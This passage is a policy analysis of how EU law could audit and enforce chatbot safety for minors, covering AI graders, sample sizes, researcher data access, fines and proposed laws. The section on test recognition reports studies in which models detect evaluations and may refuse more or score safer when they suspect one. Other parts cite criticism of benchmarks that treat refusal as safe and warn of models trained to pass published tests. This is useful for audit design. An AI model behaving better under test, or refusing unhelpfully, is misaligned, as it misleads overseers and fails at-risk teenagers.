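Clinicians would need 18,000 hours to read 72,000 conversations at 15 minutes each, so an AI model would have to do most of the grading. Mock and colleagues had ten clinicians review 30 conversations, with three reading each one. Their AI grader matched the majority in 91% of the 612 judgements where at least two of the three clinicians agreed. This is limited evidence that the grader can rate replies, because most of those judgements were about whether a criterion applied to the conversation at all. Only 58 tested whether the grader rated the chatbot's reply as the clinicians did, an average of fewer than three for each of the 22 criteria.

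In a study by Weilnhammer and colleagues, 27 clinicians gave 488 ratings of single chatbot replies. The correlation between a clinician's ratings and the AI grader's was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The AI grader was therefore about as good as one more clinician, but this is a low standard because clinicians disagree so much. Ratings by two AI graders from different companies had a correlation of 0.91, though they were for whole conversations, which are easier to rate consistently. The two graders may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistakes, so an auditor should not substitute a second AI grader for a clinician.

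The choice of grader can also change the score. Weilnhammer and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 using an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own as both the simulated user and the grader. Claude's score for worrying behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 10. It remained the safest of the nine chatbots, but with a pass mark fixed at 1.5, it would have passed the first test and failed the second. The auditor should keep the same tools from year to year and avoid a grader made by the company under audit.

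Graders also need sound criteria. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with young people in vulnerable situations. Each saw two or three messages from a young person, with answers from two chatbots. The practitioners identified answers that looked appropriate but could do harm, and wanted chatbots to lead young people to human support instead of replacing it. Cha and colleagues criticise existing child-safety test sets for treating refusal as the safe answer, since a refusal may discourage a teenager who was already reluctant to seek help. They also found that messages in some test sets read like an adult trying to trick a chatbot. The study covered only single exchanges, but it supports counting an unhelpful refusal as a failure.

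Computing may cost less than human review. Published studies rarely give the price of a conversation, so the figures here are invented. If the chatbot, the simulated teenager and the grader together cost €0.50 per conversation, 72,000 conversations would cost €36,000. If the grader flagged 2% of them and a clinician spent 15 minutes on each, the review would take 360 hours. With ten scenarios and four versions, the totals would be €1.44 million and 14,400 hours, or more than eight clinicians working full time for a year. The auditor would also have to check some of the conversations the grader passed. If the grader missed one failure in five, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,750 conversations with no failures flagged, instead of 3,000.

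### What "reasonable assurance" could mean

An auditor can reach reasonable assurance about a chatbot only for a specific claim. "ChatGPT responds safely to teenagers" is too broad to test. A usable conclusion would be that, with 95% confidence, a named version failed in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations in which a simulated 15-year-old mentioned self-harm in German. The 95% is illustrative, because the audit rules do not express reasonable assurance as a percentage. The auditor would also have to state its materiality threshold as a failure rate, so that readers could see how many failures it would accept.

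Some harms are too rare for any realistic test to detect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any maximum number of tests, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a sample contains no failures, the lower bound on the failure rate is zero. A clean audit therefore cannot distinguish a chatbot that fails once in a million conversations from one that never fails. If 12 million teenagers in the EU each held five conversations a week with the first chatbot, it would fail about 60 times a week.

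The audit is still useful, because the DSA requires safeguards to be effective, not perfect. Tests can find common failures and show whether a safeguard reduces them. To find rare failures, the auditor has to look at real conversations.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations lose their value if the chatbot behaves better in tests than with real teenagers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time and the weakest 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The collection included many coding sessions but no dedicated set of conversations with teenagers. The study asked the models directly, so it shows that they can tell the difference, but not whether they do so unprompted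 or change their behaviour.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test in their reasoning refused more often and got inflated safety scores. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026), models said they suspected a safety test in 10.9% of responses. They refused in about 80% of those, a higher rate than when they voiced no suspicion. This is only a correlation, and prompts that look like safety tests may be more dangerous, which could explain the higher refusal rate.

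Experiments that change a prompt's wording are more informative. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that telling open models a grader would assess the reply reduced their compliance with harmful requests by about five percentage points. But telling them that the situation was real had a similar effect, so the models may just have become more careful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect when reasoning models stated that they were being tested. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

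Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot recognised their audit. That is encouraging, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. More tests would not solve this problem, because if a model behaves differently whenever it infers a test, they would only measure that behaviour again.

An auditor can reduce the problem by starting from real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI that removes the last reply from a real conversation and has a new model write another, so the teenager's messages are genuine. But the earlier replies still come from the old model, and Li and colleagues found traces of it even after replacing up to nine messages. The auditor also cannot learn from this method how a teenager would have reacted to the new reply. The auditor would do best to compare the failure rates in simulated and real conversations,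 and to investigate any case where the chatbot failed much less often in the simulations.

### Analysing real conversations without reading them all

In 2024, Anthropic described Clio, one system for studying private conversations. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, drops groups that are too small, and shows analysts only descriptions of the remaining groups. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio reproduced the distribution of topics with 94% accuracy.

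Topics are easier to recognise than failures, because a summary such as "user asks for advice about sleep" may omit the one sentence that hinted at suicide. Dropping small groups protects privacy, but it also removes rare harms and languages with few speakers from the results. In the earlier estimate for Malta, only about four 15-year-olds a week showed explicit signs of suicidal intent, so a minimum group size of 20 would hide them all.

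A classifier that counts specific failures would be more useful for an audit than a map of topics. The auditor could measure how many failures the classifier misses by hiding test conversations among the real ones. If the auditor planted 200 known failures and the classifier found 150, its detection rate would be 75%. A count of 900 failures in real conversations would then suggest about 1,200 actual failures, if the planted ones were as hard to spot as the real ones. Clinicians would still have to read a small sample of conversations, with names and places removed, because false alarms could inflate the count.

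### What researchers can request under Article 40

Article 40 gives outsiders two routes to data. As Vermeulen and Lemoine explain, one of these, Article 40(4), lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks or assess whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate. Researchers apply to a national coordinator and must show that they need the data, can keep it secure and will publish their results free of charge. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, the coordinator for ChatGPT, decides whether to send OpenAI a formal request. OpenAI then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

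Useful data to request would include the number of detected crises by age and language, the error rates of age prediction, and the results of experiments with different versions of ChatGPT. The Commission's 2025 rules on data access cite tests of new features before launch as an example of data researchers may request. Totals for each group could be enough to compare two versions usefully without revealing any conversation.

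Article 40(12) covers data that are publicly accessible in a service's interface. Researchers do not need a university post to use it, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it extends to non-profit organisations. It covers a great deal on Instagram, but on ChatGPT it may cover little more than the directory of custom GPTs and perhaps conversations that users have published. Researchers could argue that replies to their own prompts are publicly accessible too, since anyone can obtain them, but Article 40(12) does not expressly give them a right to run test accounts. OpenAI might therefore close such accounts for breaking its terms of use.

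Private conversations are harder to share than public posts. The author of a public post has chosen to show it to others, and anyone can check a researcher's description against the original. A teenager who tells ChatGPT about an illness has not chosen to make it public. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about health and sex life, and the conversation may also describe parents or friends who have never used ChatGPT. Removing names does not always prevent identification, because a girl with diabetes whose father coaches handball in a particular village is easy to identify without her name.

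The safest arrangement is often for researchers to write a classifier, run it on OpenAI's secure system and take away only totals. But OpenAI would then learn what they were looking for, and other researchers could not easily check the result. Teenagers could also donate copies of their own conversations. But research with minors often requires a parent's consent, and Cha and colleagues note that the young people at highest risk are then the least likely to take part.

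### Changes to the audit rules

The European Commission could make most of the necessary changes by amending its delegated regulation on audits. The regulation's recitals already mention some of the right tools, such as generative models and adversarial testing, but recitals do not oblige auditors to use them.

| Subject | Present rule | Possible amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tests | Direct tests only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or thinks them necessary | Always test generative AI services with accounts of different ages, long conversations and all 24 languages, and report the margin of error |
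| Model versions | Samples must reflect changes to the service during the year | Keep a working copy of every widely used version until the audit is complete |
| Benchmarks | The provider's own benchmarks are the basis for the audit criteria | Add minimum criteria for minors that the provider does not set |
| Expertise | The team must jointly have the necessary skills | Include a practitioner with experience in child safety |
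| Logs | Access to all necessary data, including personal data | List the required records, such as failure counts by age and the results of experiments |
| Updates | An audit at least once a year, and more often "in certain cases" | Repeat a core set of tests after each major update |

Requiring a child safety expert would be the easiest change for the Commission to fit within the existing rules. The regulation already allows audit firms to form a consortium or hire subcontractors, and it names algorithms and fundamental rights as fields where they may need help. The Commission could add child safety to that list. The independence rules could exclude clinicians who have advised OpenAI, as well as the company's outside testers.

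The proposal to retain old model versions is the most legally doubtful. The DSA lets the Commission regulate how auditors work, and OpenAI could argue that a duty to store old models goes beyond that power. The Commission could reply that an auditor cannot test a version that no longer exists and that providers must already cooperate with the audit. A stored model is also a security risk, since anyone who stole it could run it without filters. OpenAI could limit that risk by keeping the copies on its own servers and letting the auditor send prompts to them.

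The Commission could publish independent benchmarks in guidelines on Article 35 or ask a standards body to draft them with clinicians and teenagers. Because clinicians often disagree, the benchmarks should begin with failures that almost all of them recognise, such as a chatbot helping someone hide a suicide attempt. Providers could still add their own benchmarks for cases on which clinicians disagree.

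The most obvious objection to such an audit is its cost. Running all 2.9 million conversations would be excessive for a chatbot that fails in the first 30. Testing in stages would avoid most of that expense, and after an update the auditor could repeat only the core set. The auditor could also rely on the provider's tests and rerun some of them. If OpenAI reported a 2% failure rate from 72,000 conversations and the auditor found 5% in a random 1,000 of the same scripts, chance could not explain the gap. Rerunning tests would not reveal scenarios that OpenAI had left out, so the auditor would still have to add its own.

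Letting auditors read chat logs raises greater privacy concerns than having them test the chatbot with simulated conversations, which contain no real user's secrets. The regulation already lets auditors see personal data where necessary, so an amendment could reduce the intrusion by requiring them to start with aggregate data and justify each conversation they read. Even then, some teenagers might confide less in a chatbot if they knew an auditor might read their conversations.

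A provider could also train its model to pass the tests. This would be a problem if the model learned only the published scripts, rather than how to respond well to any teenager in the same situation. An auditor could detect this by keeping half of its scenarios secret. If ChatGPT failed in 3% of the published scenarios and 12% of equally difficult secret ones, the published result would be misleading. Secrecy is hard to maintain because every test leaves a record on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI must be able to see the evidence for a negative conclusion. The auditor could run the secret scenarios from unidentified accounts, give OpenAI the failed transcripts afterwards, and then retire those scenarios. Clinicians would have to write new ones every year.

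## Supervision, fines and the overlap with other laws

An auditor who finds that ChatGPT misses signs of suicide risk can report the failure but cannot make OpenAI fix it. Only the European Commission can enforce the duties in Articles 33 to 43 of the DSA.

### The Commission's powers

An investigation usually begins with a request for information. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, the company has to answer, and the Commission can fine it up to 1% of its yearly turnover for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Commission can also interview people who agree to talk, inspect offices, and order a company to explain its algorithms and open its databases. It could demand that OpenAI hand over ChatGPT's standing instructions, the error rates of its age prediction and the results of experiments with different versions.

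The European Commission can order a company to preserve documents, as it did with X's files on Grok in January 2026. Such an order might not help an auditor who needs a retired model, because a model is hard to describe as a document.

After opening formal proceedings, the Commission can impose interim measures if users risk serious damage and the evidence already points to a breach. It could, for example, suspend a new voice mode for teenagers while it investigates. The TikTok Lite case ended without such measures when the Commission made the commitments TikTok had offered binding.

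Without commitments, the Commission can issue preliminary findings, hear the company's reply and adopt a final decision. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.8 billion, plus up to €4.1 million for each day it failed to comply with the decision. Actual fines have been much lower than €1.8 billion, such as the €550 million for AliExpress.

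The follow-up to a decision may help teenagers more than the fine does. A company that has broken the top-tier duties must submit an action plan that includes an independent audit of the promised changes, and the Commission decides whether the plan is good enough. The Commission could use this step to insist on long test conversations with simulated teenagers, which the ordinary audit rules leave largely to the auditor. Blocking a service is a last resort that requires a court order and a persistent breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening people's lives or safety.

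### The Commission and Coimisiún na Meán

The Commission and the coordinator in the provider's home country share enforcement of the DSA's other duties on very large services. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán can enforce those duties for ChatGPT as long as the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same breach.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, has little to enforce if ChatGPT is a search engine, because search engines have few duties outside the top tier. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that both the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general search engine duties since 2024. If custom GPTs make part of ChatGPT a platform, Coimisiún na Meán could also enforce Article 28 against that part. The dispute over ChatGPT's legal category therefore affects both which rules apply and which regulator can act for a teenager.

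A parent in Vienna who believes that ChatGPT has broken the DSA can complain to the Austrian coordinator, which can pass the complaint to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If the complaint concerns systemic risks, Coimisiún na Meán cannot fine OpenAI, but it can ask the Commission to examine the matter. It may have more influence through its decisions on researchers' data requests, since those decisions affect what evidence about ChatGPT exists.

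### How long cases take

The Commission designated Temu at the end of May 2024 and fined it almost exactly two years later. Other cases have taken longer.

| Case | Proceedings opened | Result by early December 2026 | Time from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | Binding commitments, August 2024 | 105 days |
| Temu | October 2024 | Fine, May 2026 | Almost 19 months |
| X, transparency | December 2023 | Fine, December 2025 | Almost 24 months |
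| AliExpress | March 2024 | Fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, protection of minors | May 2024 | Provisional findings | More than 30 months so far |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | Provisional findings | More than 33 months so far |

If the Commission read OpenAI's first risk assessment in January 2027 and opened a case in March, it would reach a decision between October 2028 and July 2029 at the pace of the Temu and AliExpress cases. By then, OpenAI would have replaced ChatGPT's default model six to nine times if it did so four times a year. A 15-year-old affected by the original fault would be 16 or 17, and might be an adult before the courts decided an appeal.

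With a late decision, the Commission can still punish a company for a poor risk assessment, even if the model is no longer in use, and show other companies what it expects. But only interim measures, commitments or a voluntary fix can protect teenagers who use the product during the investigation.

The delay is partly due to the wording of the law. To prove a breach of Article 35, the Commission has to show that a company's whole set of safeguards was inadequate, which is much harder than proving that a feature exists. In September 2026, a senior Commission official made a similar point, saying that a list of child safety dos and don'ts could speed up DSA enforcement (Brandstätter, 2026, *Online platforms could face child-safety dos and don’ts list, EU official says*).

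### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates both AI systems, such as chatbots, and the general-purpose models inside them, regardless of how many users they have. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (Latham & Watkins, *Deciphering the EU AI Act*). The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI has signed the code of practice that explains how to meet these duties.

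The code does little to protect lonely teenagers. Harmful manipulation is one of its four specified risks, but the definition concerns the strategic manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It does not fit an AI companion that gradually becomes a 14-year-old's only confidant well. Signatories must also look for other risks to public health and fundamental rights, which could include emotional dependence, but the code gives developers much more freedom to leave it out than Article 34 of the DSA does.

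Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk rules apply to a model embedded in a designated platform or search engine. The provider is then presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. OpenAI would therefore examine ChatGPT's conversations about self-harm under the DSA, and whether it gives users help with biological weapons under the AI Act.

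The presumption probably saves OpenAI little work, because OpenAI also sells access to the same models to other companies, whose homework apps and companion chatbots are mostly not designated services. It still needs to meet the AI Act's duties for those models. The recital could cause harm if a provider used a poor DSA assessment as an excuse to skip testing its model. But the Commission can reject that excuse, because it supervises both sets of duties and no article of the AI Act repeats the presumption.

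Recital 119 of the AI Act supports treating a chatbot that searches the web as a search engine. Recital 120 links the Act's labelling rules to the DSA, because marking artificial content helps very large services find and limit deceptive material. A label may help a school show that an intimate picture of a pupil is fake, but it does not stop classmates from sharing it.

Article 5 of the AI Act more directly addresses the harms that concern parents. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. 5Rights Foundation welcomed the Commission's guidelines on the ban in *AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of children are now illegal*. An authority must prove that the system exploited the vulnerability, that this materially distorted the person's behaviour or was meant to, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. The guidelines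 give the example of an AI toy that urges children to attempt increasingly risky challenges. An AI companion that tells a 14-year-old it will be sad if she leaves is harder to judge, because one such message rarely causes significant harm and the effect of hundreds is difficult to prove.

*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, reviewed EU law and tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It found that the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI is of limited use against companion chatbots because it is unclear which of their practices count as manipulative. *Deathly Chatbots Under the AI Act* reaches a similar conclusion from the Character.AI case, arguing that the Act pays too little attention to systems that affect a person's emotions over a long period.

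The AI Act's transparency duty is easier to enforce but achieves less. According to Lejman's *Same NPC, Different Rules*, Article 50 has applied across the EU since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, but most teenagers who confide in a chatbot probably know that already.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that grades pupils, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI in regulated products to August 2028. It also added the ban on tools that undress people in images. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, less than six months after the surge of sexualised images from Grok. The Commission's DSA case over the same images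 was still open in December. Legislators could act this quickly partly because they were already negotiating the other changes, but the example shows that a specific ban can be adopted before a decision is reached under a general duty.

### A companion chatbot with three million users

A hypothetical company with 60 employees runs a companion app with three million monthly users in the EU, 600,000 of them minors. The company writes all the characters itself and rents its model from a larger firm. The app does not search the web.

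| Duty | Law | Does it apply to the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to a machine | AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless this is obvious |
| Do not exploit a child's age in a way likely to cause significant harm | AI Act, Article 5 | Yes, but a breach is hard to prove |
| Test the model for systemic risks | AI Act, Article 55 | No, the duty falls on the model's developer if the model is in this category |
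| Have a legal basis for using personal data, with extra protection for data on health and sex life | General Data Protection Regulation | Yes |
| Do not directly urge children to buy | Consumer law | Yes |
| Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors | DSA, Article 28 | No, the app is not a platform |
| Assess and reduce risks to minors' well-being, and pay for an audit | DSA, Articles 34–37 | No, the app is neither a platform nor a search engine |
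| Avoid design likely to create emotional dependence | EU KIDS Act, Article 14 | Not yet, this is a proposal |

No law in force expressly requires this company to check whether its characters recognise a suicidal teenager or whether minors become dependent on them, or to have an outsider check its findings. In May 2026, the European Parliament's research service wrote that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions, though several general laws might apply (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026).

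Data protection law is currently the most practical route to action. If the company relies on consent to process a child's data, it needs a parent's consent for children below a national age limit of between 13 and 16, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains. The company must also collect no more data than it needs and assess the risks of intrusive processing in advance. Authorities can fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

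Italy has already applied data protection rules to a companion chatbot. In February 2023 its data protection authority ordered the American company behind Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million for failings that included the lack of an effective age check. Regulators can therefore use these rules quickly against a small service, as Replika had far fewer users than the DSA threshold requires. But data protection authorities mainly examine whether a company may use what a teenager tells a chatbot about self-harm, not whether the chatbot responds well.

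A family could also sue under new EU product liability rules, which treat software as a product and cover medically recognised psychological harm. The rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In Europe, they weaken OpenAI's argument in the American lawsuits that ChatGPT is a service. The family would still have to show that the app was defective and caused the harm, although a court can presume either one when the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

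### Which law to change

Five proposals would do more for minors who use chatbots.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Add chatbots to the DSA as a category | Campaign proposal for the 2027 review | Depends on the duties and any user threshold |
| Make companions high-risk under the AI Act | Would require an amendment | Controls before the app goes on sale |
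| Adopt the EU KIDS Act | Commission proposal of 17 September 2026 | Design duties and a risk assessment before launch |
| Adopt the Digital Fairness Act | Commission proposal of 11 November 2026 | Limits on unfair commercial practices |
| Set a minimum age of 16 | Parliament's non-binding resolution of November 2025 | No users under 13, and parental consent from 13 to 15 |

CCDH wants the 2027 review of the DSA to add "online chatbots" as a category alongside platforms and search engines, according to slides published by Better Internet for Kids. This would settle whether the DSA covers chatbot conversations that don't involve search, and it would extend audits and researchers' access to data to chatbots that do not search at all. It would not help with small companion chatbots unless the legislature also attached basic duties to the new category. The change would also be slow. The DSA took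 38 months from proposal to full application. If the Commission proposed the change in November 2027, when its evaluation is due, and the process took as long again, the new rules would apply from January 2031, when someone aged 13 in December 2026 would be 17.

Classifying AI companions as high-risk under the AI Act would require providers of any size to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight before putting a product on the market. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own, but only in areas already listed, such as education and employment. Companionship is not a listed area, so the Parliament and the Council, which have just postponed the Act's high-risk rules, would have to amend the Act.

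The proposed EU KIDS Act comes closest to filling the gap. Article 14 would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Roeingh explains that providers would have to assess risks before deployment and monitor them afterwards. By default, they could not reuse what a minor had said in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Fines could reach 6% of turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*).

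Galissaire (2026) points out in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the protections would apply unless age assurance had established that the user was over 18. This resembles the design that gives the teenage version to everyone without proof of age, which misses few minors but inconveniences many adults.

Roeingh notes that Article 14 of the proposal does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training is one source of flattering, humanlike replies. Micro and small firms would have to assess risks before deployment but not monitor them afterwards. Monitoring is the more useful duty because dependence develops over months, yet small companion services would be exempt from it. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the chatbot rules but asks for independently verified protections. Smalley's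 *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026) reports that the proposal also needs the agreement of the Parliament and the member states.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would turn the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific duties, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Consumer law suits a case where a companion chatbot pleads with a teenager to renew a subscription, but it is a poor fit when a free chatbot overlooks a sign of self-harm, because no sale is involved. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*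 (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal protects consumers well enough when they deal with AI agents.

In November 2025, the Parliament called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent (European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*). The Commission took up the idea for social media, with 15 as the age for opening an account alone, but chose a different approach for chatbots.

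Parental consent is a weak safeguard because parents can hardly supervise conversations they do not know about. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, reports on a June 2026 survey of 970 French children and teenagers. Among those aged 11 and 12, 40% used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while parents' answers suggested 26%. Of the users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it.

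Still, an age limit for companions alone makes more sense than one for all chatbots, because the paediatricians' tests suggest that teenagers who moved from a companion to ChatGPT might get better answers. The limit would need a workable definition of a companion, because ChatGPT can act as one too, and Roeingh finds the KIDS Act's boundary between the two categories hard to predict.

### California and Australia

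*How countries are regulating AI companion chatbots to protect children* (Olunrewaju) compares rules that other governments have already written for companion chatbots. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies regardless of how many users a service has. Operators must publish a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and refer users at risk to crisis services. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it is time for a break, and they must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

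Few teenagers would see that reminder in ChatGPT, because under 2% of them chat for that long without a break, according to OpenAI. The duty to have a suicide procedure is probably more valuable, because it also applies in much shorter conversations. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement does not depend on a regulator's priorities. Operators' first yearly reports to the state, which will include the number of crisis referrals, are not due until July 2027, so they cannot yet show whether the law works.

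Australia relies on industry codes that its online safety regulator, eSafety, can enforce. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion services that can produce sexual or self-harm content to keep minors from accessing it, using age checks where necessary. Penalties can reach 49.5 million Australian dollars. In October 2025, before the codes applied, eSafety ordered four companion companies, including the one behind Character.AI, to explain how they protected children. This approach reaches small services quickly, but it focuses on harmful content, so a chatbot that never mentions sex or self-harm could still encourage a teenager to withdraw from friends.

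### Objections to further rules

Duplicate supervision is a problem. If the KIDS Act became law, ChatGPT's memory for a 15-year-old would fall under that act, the DSA and data protection law. Galissaire explains that authorities under the AI Act would supervise the KIDS Act's chatbot rules, while the DSA's enforcers would supervise its social media rules. OpenAI might therefore have to justify the same feature to the Commission's DSA staff, its AI Office and Ireland's data protection authority. The laws could also set different requirements. Under the DSA, OpenAI could keep memory on for teenagers if tests showed that this improved its replies, whereas the KIDS Act would allow memory to be on by default only where safety required it.

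The proposal tells authorities to coordinate, but a single risk assessment that satisfies every regulator would save companies more work. The risk of being fined twice is smaller than it seems because the EU's Court of Justice allows two authorities to punish the same conduct only if the laws pursue different aims, the authorities coordinate closely and the total penalty is proportionate.

Companies also object to the burden. At a conference in November 2026, Commissioner Michael McGrath said the Commission wanted to simplify digital rules and avoid duplication without lowering standards (Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*). The Commission had proposed another regulation two months earlier, which makes his assurance less convincing. A better reply is that the cost depends on the duty. The companion company with 60 employees could test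 a few hundred scripted conversations before a launch for far less than the cost of a full DSA audit.

Some critics think lawmakers are choosing the wrong safeguards. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The argument is persuasive against closing general chatbots to all teenagers, but weaker against a duty to recognise a crisis, which is itself a targeted safeguard.

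The US government objects to the DSA on political grounds, calling it censorship of American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, it imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, and on several campaigners, including the head of CCDH. Its trade office also threatened restrictions on European service companies.

This objection is a weak criticism of rules on chatbots and minors. The first two fines for poor risk assessments went to Chinese-owned marketplaces, and a duty to help a suicidal 15-year-old does not favour any political opinion. American legislators want similar rules, and the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a bill in Congress, would require independent audits of AI chatbots for child safety. The threat of tariffs is more serious, because they could hurt European firms that have nothing to do with chatbots. In a trade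 dispute, specific duties that apply equally to European, Chinese and American products would be easier to defend than a broad duty whose meaning the Commission decides case by case.
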